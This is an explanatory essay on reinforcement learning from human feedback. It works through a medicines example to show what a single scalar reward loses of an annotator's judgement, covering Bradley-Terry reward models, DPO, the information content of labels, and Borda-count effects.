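# What a single reward number loses of a human judgement when language models are trained on it

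## How does a human judgement become one number?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, on people's opinions of the models' answers. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes the model fluent, but predicting what someone on the internet would write next is a different task from answering a question well. So the developer collects judgements from people who read the model's answers, and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the kind of answers they liked. The adjustment aims to increase a scalar reward, a single number for how good an answer was, and a reader's opinion of an answer can affect the model only through that number.

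Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the model produces two answers. Answer A warns of a dangerous interaction in plain prose. Answer B is friendly and well laid out but doesn't mention the interaction. An annotator, someone paid to compare answers, reads both and thinks that A warns of the danger, that B reads better, and that A's last paragraph is redundant. The annotator clicks on A, which adds one row to the dataset containing the question, the two answers and the verdict "A over B".

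### The label

Asking for comparisons in this line of work goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but people can recognise a good backflip, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. They stored each judgement in a database as the two clips and which one the person preferred. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. If the person could not compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair.

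*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Its instructions asked annotators to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, whether it was clear and accurate, and, with less weight, whether it was concise and matched the post's style. The instructions gave no fixed rule for trading one of these against another, so annotators had to use their own judgement. They then marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better, and could explain the decision on the website. The researchers used the confidence ratings when choosing among finished reward models, but the only part of the annotator's judgement that entered the training formula was which summary they preferred.

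Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at Anthropic that also reduced human preferences to a binary signal for training, even though annotators had used an eight-point scale to express how strongly they preferred an answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so each ranking yields many "A over B" rows. Annotators also recorded whether an answer made things up, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. An annotator could have ticked such a box for answer B in the medicines case. The team used these labels for evaluation and based the reward on the rankings alone.

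### The reward model

Training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgements than people can supply. Stiennon's team had about 65,000 human comparisons, but a single training run needed a score for each of a million sampled summaries. Researchers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the annotators would have said. It usually begins as a copy of the language model, with the final layer, which outputs word probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number.

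Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to answer A. Strictly it is a score for the question and the answer together, since the same text can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. The annotators never supply r(A). They supply only verdicts, and a formula has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

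P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

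Training then adjusts r to make the verdicts in the dataset as probable as possible. For the medicines row, this means minimising −log P(A over B). If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8, it predicts a 38% chance that the annotator picks A. The annotator did pick A, so the update raises r(A) and lowers r(B) in proportion to the 62% by which the prediction fell short. Once r(A) is 1 higher than r(B), the shortfall is only 27%, so the push on the two scores is smaller. The update changes parameters that the reward model uses for every answer, so this one row also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A or B, which is how the model learns to score answers that no annotator has read.

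The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every answer's score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 1.3 means nothing on its own. Developers often fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their annotators had an average score of zero. The formula also treats disagreement as chance. Whether two annotators split over A and B or one annotator wavers between them, the best fit is a small gap between the two scores.

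Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other annotators with 70%. A reward model therefore predicts an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would, but it still gets more than a quarter of them wrong.

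### The policy

The language model is the policy. For any question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The probability of answer y is π₀(y) before this stage of training and π(y) afterwards. Before this stage, the developer has normally trained the model on example answers written by people, so π₀ is already a passable assistant.

In the training loop, the policy produces an answer to a question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in these papers usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward model gives one score for the whole answer, once it is complete. If the policy produces something like answer A, a single number covers both the warning and the redundant last paragraph.

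Developers can run this loop on the reward alone, but they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the average runs over the answers that the new policy produces. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same answers, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model met in its own training, where its scores are most trustworthy. Their runs also give a feel for β. With the same reward model and the same starting policy, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 raised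 the final divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0.

For a fixed reward, the best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with its earlier history:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, we can call the right-hand side q(y) and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π, q). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals q.

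The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), so an answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. In this ideal form, training only reweights the answers the model could already give, each by a factor that depends only on its score.

Let A and B now stand for two kinds of answer to the medicines question, plain ones with the warning and polished ones without it, and suppose that all answers of the same kind get the same reward. The old policy produces A 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the reward model scores A higher by 1. With β at 1, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by about 2.7, so B remains slightly more common. With β at 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and A leads by about five to two. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and B almost disappears. Depending on β, the same gap in reward can shift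 the balance between the two kinds slightly or nearly eliminate one of them. The same arithmetic would favour B if the reward model had scored B higher.

Real training only approximates this ideal, because the algorithm samples a limited number of answers and runs for a limited number of steps. It still works well, and any criticism of what the single number leaves out should take that into account. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

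### Other labels, and rewards that are not opinions

Besides preference comparisons, developers can collect binary feedback on a single answer, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many products show under each answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) devised a way to train a policy directly on these labels. They tested it by splitting existing comparisons, so that "A over B" became one desirable answer and one undesirable answer with no link between them. The method matched or beat a leading comparison-based method on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Its appeal is mostly practical, since thumbs ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

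Star ratings grade one answer on a scale, typically from 1 to 5. Unlike a thumbs up or down, they record how strongly the rater approves, but developers often convert them into comparisons before training. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, is a different way of using a label, not a different label. It skips the separate reward model. The trick is to take the expression for r(y) that came out of the exponential solution and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the awkward constant Z cancels, leaving

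P(A over B) = sigmoid(β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to annotators' choices by raising the probability of the preferred answer, A, relative to B. Each answer still has a scalar reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before DPO training. DPO uses the same "A over B" records as reward-model training and makes the same assumption about how people choose, so dropping the reward model does not recover the annotators' reasons.

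Some rewards do not summarise a human judgement. If the task is to write code, the developer can run unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This reward is also a scalar, and policies train on it in much the same way. It can still be crude. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on its model of that name, describes training on software tasks that run for up to 200 steps and end in one pass-or-fail result from hidden tests. NVIDIA's researchers found that this result sometimes wrongly rewarded or penalised the steps along the way, and they added separate penalties for malformed steps.

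Developers now combine several of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models on reward signals that include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. Someone has to choose those weights, much as Stiennon's annotators had to decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against style.

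NVIDIA does part of the combining later. It trains separate specialist models, some on automatic checks and one, for chat, on a learned reward, and then trains the final model to match the relevant specialist word by word. The chat specialist's reward model is a large language model that reasons before it scores and can apply several written principles. Given answers A and B and principles about accuracy and presentation, it would score the pair on each principle separately and then reach an overall judgement. Only the overall scores serve as the reward during reinforcement learning.

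## What does a single label leave out?

In the medicines example, everything that the reward model can learn about the annotator's judgement comes from one row, "A over B".

### What is missing from the row

The label does not record which quality decided the choice. The annotator picked A for its warning, but someone who dislikes chatty answers might have picked A for its plain prose and produced the same row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that a label on a pair of answers does not determine how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how they would compare two longer answers.

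The row also leaves out how strongly the annotator felt. They may think B could put someone in hospital, or that the two answers are close in quality and most people would check with a pharmacist anyway.

A single label doesn't identify which part of an answer led the rater to choose it. Suppose a rater prefers answer A because it includes a warning, even though its last paragraph is redundant. When training raises the score of answers that resemble A, it can reward the redundant paragraph as well as the warning.

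The annotator could have improved both answers by cutting A's last paragraph and adding the warning to B. B with the warning might have been the best answer, but the annotator couldn't vote for it because it wasn't on the screen.

Suppose next that A had mentioned the interaction but got the dose wrong. The annotator might still have clicked on A as the less dangerous of two bad answers, and the row would look the same. A tie button doesn't fix this. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave annotators one option for both kinds of tie, "Equally Good/Bad", and dropped ties before training on comparisons because the usual formula can't learn from them. A star rating or a thumbs-down does record that an answer was bad, but not why.

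Finally, the row doesn't record who would have judged otherwise. A pharmacist and a hurried patient might choose different answers, but often only one person judges a given pair. When several people judge it and split evenly, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that they may have found the answers equally good or failed to notice an important difference. A rater who skims could easily miss one sentence about a drug interaction.

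### Counting the bits

Part of what a label leaves out can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A label with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, and it carries that much only if all the values are equally likely and the annotator makes no mistakes.

| Label | Possible values | Maximum information |
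|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two answers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with a tie option | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Eight-point strength of preference | 8 | 3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.47 bits |

Early Anthropic work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but trained on only the binary choice, which kept at most one bit out of a possible three. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons but far fewer than 36 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from the others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, the comparison "A over C" adds nothing. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

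Real labels carry less than the maximum because annotators make mistakes. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which gives p ≈ 0.84. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because agreement alone can't distinguish annotators who are usually right from annotators who are usually wrong.) If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability p carries

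1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. At 84% this is about 0.36 bit. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three projects, and the same arithmetic turns these into 0.20 and 0.44 bit.

These figures are probably too high. If a polished layout misleads two annotators in the same way, they agree on the wrong answer, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Less careful labelling also reduces the information sharply. An annotator who is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 bit per label, and one who is right 55% of the time supplies 0.007, so halving the margin over chance cuts the information to about a quarter. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives a similar rule for attention: when attention is low, the information in a label grows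 with the square of that attention. Under that rule, one label made with twice the attention carries as much information as four made with less.

Suppose the annotator writes a 50-word explanation instead. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the information in English by having someone guess a text letter by letter. The more predictable a letter is, the less information it carries. Given the preceding 100 letters, the guesser got the next one right on the first attempt 80 times out of 100. From the numbers of guesses, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces, or very roughly one bit. Cover and King later used a gambling method on the same text and put the upper bound at 1.25 bits, according to Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996).

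An average English word has 4.5 letters, so 50 words with their spaces come to about 275 characters. At about one bit per character, they carry about 275 bits, more than 700 times the 0.36 bit in a noisy comparison.

I think that ratio overstates the loss, because most of those bits are irrelevant to training. Some of them only record whether the annotator wrote "dangerous" or "hazardous". A form could ask which of four qualities decided the choice, which of eight sentences mattered most, and whether each of the two answers was good enough to send to a user. The replies would carry at most 2, 3 and 2 bits. Those seven bits would cover a good part of what the row omits and are still about 20 times as much as a noisy comparison provides, although annotators would make mistakes on the form too. But only free text could include a reason that the form's designer didn't anticipate, such as that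 the interaction matters only above a certain dose.

### One reward per answer

Later stages of training can't add information about what the annotators wanted beyond what their labels contain. Stiennon's team had about 65,000 comparisons, which contain at most 65,000 bits of that information, or around 23,000 bits (three kilobytes) if the labels were as noisy as InstructGPT's. Using the reward model to score a million summaries added none. Anything else in the scores came from what the reward model had learned before it was trained on the labels.

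There is a second bottleneck between the score and the policy. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and others at that AI company, argues that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, learn roughly one bit per episode. An episode here is one complete answer and its reward. In the simplest version, the update after an episode is

update = (gradient of log π(y)) × advantage

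The gradient is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make answer y more probable. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for several answers to the same question. It determines how far to move the parameters and whether to make the answer more or less probable.

Once the policy has produced an answer, anyone with access to the policy could calculate the gradient without knowing the reward. Any information in the update about the reward function must therefore come from the advantage. If the advantage has B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. With two values, the limit is one bit, however long the answer is. Supervised training on example answers supplies roughly one bit per token (a word or piece of a word), so an example of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 bits.

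Schulman's team used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. They trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit. They compared training the whole model with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, against the model's 8 billion, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned.

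The argument applies to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end of an episode. Thinking Machines acknowledges that other algorithms could learn much more from an episode, for example by also learning to predict what they will observe. The one-bit figure assumes a reward with two values. A reward model's score can take more values, and if 1,000 levels were distinguishable, the limit would be about 10 bits. Even for a two-valued reward, one bit is only the upper limit. If the policy passes a test 1% of the time, the result carries 0.08 bit on average, and if it never passes, the result carries none.

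*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests why reinforcement learning works so well with so little information. Most of the bits in a text train the model to predict wording, while the one bit in a pass-or-fail reward concerns the task itself. A pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so a few bits about the task can improve it greatly. The post also observes that training a model on its own successful answers supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning but works less well in practice.

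I think this is a good reply to anyone who treats a low bit count as proof that a scalar reward can't teach much. But the post explicitly assumes that the reward is exactly what the developer wants. In the medicines example, the bit records which answer the annotator clicked on. The annotator could have chosen that answer for its warning or for its plain prose, and the row doesn't show which.

### Ratings against rankings

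If a label recorded a judgement faithfully, changing the format of the question shouldn't change the label much. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant model. Thirteen crowd workers rated answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw both answers together and chose the better one or called it a tie. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. Four people labelled each item, and the main comparison combined the labels of three. To compare the two formats, the researchers converted the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beats a 4 and equal ratings make a tie.

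The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. For about 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. For the remaining 14.2%, they gave opposite winners.

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement involves ties, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. The rest is still bad, because when both formats produced a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs overall, not far above the 33% expected by chance from two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and wins.

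Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between them. Even within the ranking format, one annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. But disagreement between people can't explain the mismatch when the researchers had a single language model do both jobs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings matched on just 42% of 42,000 pairs, and GPT-4's matched on 50% in a smaller test.

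Human ratings and rankings disagreed more often when the two answers were close. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.28 points when the ratings and rankings gave opposite winners, and 1.58 when they gave the same one. On a simple factual question with one right and one wrong answer, people clearly favoured the right one in both formats.

For a small subset, annotators also wrote their reasons. In one case, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people using the word "peeling", under strict rules about length and how often to use each name. Both answers broke the rules. Of the three people who compared them side by side, two preferred the longer answer, and one of those two called the other "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mostly because the longer one broke more of the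 rules. Annotators seem to have given more weight to entertainment when comparing the answers and more to the instructions when rating each one alone. Neither label on its own would have revealed this difference, though one example can't show how often it occurs.

The choice of format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When the judges ranked, using the ranking-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and using the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer would therefore find ranking data about twice as useful as rating data when evaluating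 by ranking, but see almost no difference when evaluating by rating.

A label therefore depends partly on the form the annotator filled in. "A over B" means that someone chose A when they saw it next to B. It is risky to infer that this person would rate A higher if they scored each answer separately, and riskier still to infer that A has better content.

### The strength of a preference

Training can favour the wrong answer when labels leave out the strength of a preference, even if every label records the choice accurately. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an annotator always values answers of type A at 1. The annotator values answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and counts them as 0. B is therefore worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of comparisons.

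The Bradley-Terry formula turns that 60% into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of A to B by 58. Training would nearly eliminate B-type answers, although the annotator values them four times as highly as A-type answers on average, and averaging those values would have favoured B.

The same problem arises across different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models that differ on three prompts. The first model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model leads by two to one on a count of wins.

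They prove that no training algorithm can always avoid this mistake if it is given only which answer won. In the proof, one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical datasets. The algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

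I don't think we can tell how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it, even though a lopsided vote produces a large reward gap. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both votes come out close to 100%, so the formula treats the two improvements as about equally important. Real datasets also typically contain just one comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so there is usually no vote to count.

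Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that even unlimited comparisons without any errors are not enough in general. They consider a model that can't tell certain questions apart and so has to handle them all with the same strategy. In a case built like theirs, the strategies have these values:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
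|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Z is the best strategy overall, but it doesn't come first on any question. X beats it on two questions out of three. Standard RLHF works in this setting like a voting rule that adds up rankings, and it selects X. Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning, with a lot of checking and backtracking, often resembles Z because it does a little worse than a direct answer on easy questions and much better on hard ones. Their general theorem shows that bad cases exist for every method that learns only from comparisons, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

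Developers have avoided asking people how much better one answer is, and there are reasons for this. Casper and colleagues note that numerical scores from people can be poorly calibrated, take more effort than comparisons and vary more between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum tried to get around these problems by having five annotators state how much money they would pay to get one answer instead of the other, across more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

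The researchers first tested the idea on a simple choice between two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred as a whole. In 401 such cases, training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset with a version of DPO that fits the reward gap to the stated amount. On new pairs, it favoured the preferred answer about as often as ordinary DPO, 51.6% against 51.1%, but it was right about different pairs. It scored 47.2% against ordinary DPO's 44.8% on pairs whose difference Claude, another language model, classified as substantive, but 55.6% against 66.7% on pairs whose difference was stylistic.

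That is the right direction if people care more about substance than style, but the gain on substance is small and the loss on style is much larger. The payments were also hypothetical, and an amount of money is still a single number. An annotator who would pay five dollars to get A instead of B has recorded that the difference matters, but not that the warning was the reason.

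## Can one number be enough?

A record that leaves out the annotator's reasons may still be good enough to train on. One question is whether a single number, chosen with perfect care, can express what people want from an answer. Another is whether a model can learn what people want from only one such number per answer. Critics of scalar rewards often treat these as one question, but the defence of scalar rewards is different for each.

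### What a number can express

A developer may want answers to be both accurate and easy to read, and any answer the model gives trades one against the other. Suppose the developer can say which of any two answers is better overall, and these judgements never form a cycle, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The developer can then sort any finite list of answers from worst to best and number them in order. The better of any two answers will always have the higher number, however many concerns went into the judgement.

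Positions in a list don't show how much better one answer is than the next. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to add strength in 1947, with a theorem that, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, the field leans on to justify fitting a scalar reward. The theorem is about choices between gambles, and it needs four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view at all doesn't count.
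- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same coin flip for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If someone's preferences meet these conditions, every outcome has a utility, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so in the medicines example we can assign a utility of 1 to a polished answer that includes the warning and 0 to answer B, which is polished but omits it. Suppose the developer is indifferent between the plain answer A, which includes the warning, and a gamble with a 95% chance of the best answer and a 5% chance of B. Then A has a utility of 0.95, which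 measures how much the warning matters compared with the polish. A single number can therefore represent this comparison, but annotators' labels don't supply it, because annotators normally choose between two definite answers rather than between gambles.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes a similar claim about behaviour over time: any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything that an agent observes and does. If the preference meets the four conditions above, a suitable reward always exists, because each step can earn whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering the whole history. A reward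 that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which amounts to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is how much h counts after that step. When γ is 1, an agent with an equal chance of getting either of two histories doesn't care which one is delayed by an extra step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal has a reward of this simple kind if and only if it meets all five conditions.

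The fifth condition matters less for chat assistants than for robots, because a reward model scores the answer as a whole. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that rewards that depend only on the latest step can't express some tasks. In one such task, an agent must act differently in two situations, but either action can go with either situation. An editor's rule has the same structure if it allows British or American spelling in an answer but not a mixture. A reward for the finished answer can easily express that rule, but rewards given to each word in isolation can't.

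The difficulty also arises with rules that cover several answers. Suppose an assistant may joke about politicians from both of two parties, or from neither, but not from just one. If a joke about the first party scores higher than a refusal, joking about that party alone earns a higher total than refusing both times. If it scores lower, joking only about the second party earns a higher total than joking about both. The two scores must therefore be equal, and by the same argument so must the scores for the second party. One-sided joking then earns the same total as even-handed joking, so a reward given to one answer at a time cannot express the rule. Most of what annotators look for, such as the warning in answer A, is a property of one answer, so most of the case for a scalar reward still holds.

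### The objection that there are many goals

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went well beyond Sutton in *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximising reward could account for intelligence itself, including abilities such as perception and learning. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent competing aims through "weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agreed that a scalar could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn by imitation, but argued that much of intelligence consists of balancing conflicting aims, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone without losing their trust.

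Their main technical point is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three answers get marks out of 10 for accuracy and clarity. One is right but unreadable (10 and 0), one is readable but wrong (0 and 10), and one is mediocre on both (4 and 4). If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the first two answers score 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The third answer scores 4 whatever the weights are, so it never wins, although it may be the only one useful to a reader.

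This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against scalars in general. A developer could still score each answer with a single number by taking the lower of its two marks, which gives 0, 0 and 4.

Vamplew and colleagues' second example, a lexicographic ordering, is harder to answer. In such an ordering, one aim has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. Suppose safety comes first and clarity second. A clear, safe answer is then better than an unclear, safe one, which is better than an unsafe one. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle answer, but any chance of an unsafe answer, however small, makes the gamble worse than the middle answer. No von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can therefore represent this preference. However, anyone who held it would reject a huge gain in clarity to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk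 of an unsafe answer, and a developer who lets a model answer medical questions has already accepted bigger risks than that.

Limits on averages are a more realistic exception. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that omits a needed warning in at most 1% of answers. Policy P has a helpfulness of 5 and never omits a warning. Policy Q has a helpfulness of 10 but omits one in 2% of answers, so the developer chooses P. Each policy is then mixed half and half with one that always refuses, which has a helpfulness of 0 and omits no needed warnings. The mixture with P has a helpfulness of 2.5. The mixture with Q has a helpfulness of 5 and omits a warning in exactly 1% of answers, so the developer now prefers it, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such constrained goals don't always fit their definition of a goal.

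Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument, which seems to me the most important for RLHF. An agent that receives separate rewards for separate aims can adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, but one that has only seen the total lacks the information to do so. Preference labels have the same weakness. If a developer decides after launch that warnings should count for more, the existing "A over B" labels already contain the annotators' old trade-off, and the developer can't separate its parts to reweight them.

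Annotators may not have consistent preferences for a number to represent. Lambert thinks that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular when the choices are complex. The mismatch that Bansal's team found between ratings and rankings also suggests inconsistency. Bowling and colleagues answer the general worry about human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of people pursuing it. That works as a defence of the reward hypothesis, but a reward model has to learn from the behaviour, which may not reveal a suitable number even if one exists.

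### When raters differ in ways the data don't record

Even if every annotator is perfectly consistent, a dataset usually mixes the choices of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator was, how attentive they were, or whether they were asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

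They proved that when hidden context affects the labels, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For answer a, the count is

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a over b)

where P(a over b) is the share of all raters who choose a, and an answer scores one half against itself. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

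Suppose that 60% of the people who judge the medicines question are careful readers, who notice the missing warning, and 40% are skimmers, who don't. Besides A and B, the data include answer C, a copy of B with typos. The first two rows below show how much each kind of reader values each answer.

| | A: plain, with warning | B: polished, no warning | C: B with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers (60%) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
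| Skimmers (40%) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, because everyone dislikes C's errors. The Borda counts are therefore (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 for A and (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 for B, so B ranks first. The best-fitting rewards give the same order and predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

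Without C in the data, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 would multiply the ratio of A to B by 58. With C included, it multiplies the ratio of B to A by 21, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B gained only because the data included comparisons with a worse version of it, and the resulting model leaves out a warning that most raters wanted.

Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the careful readers all pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.43 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of Borda voting.

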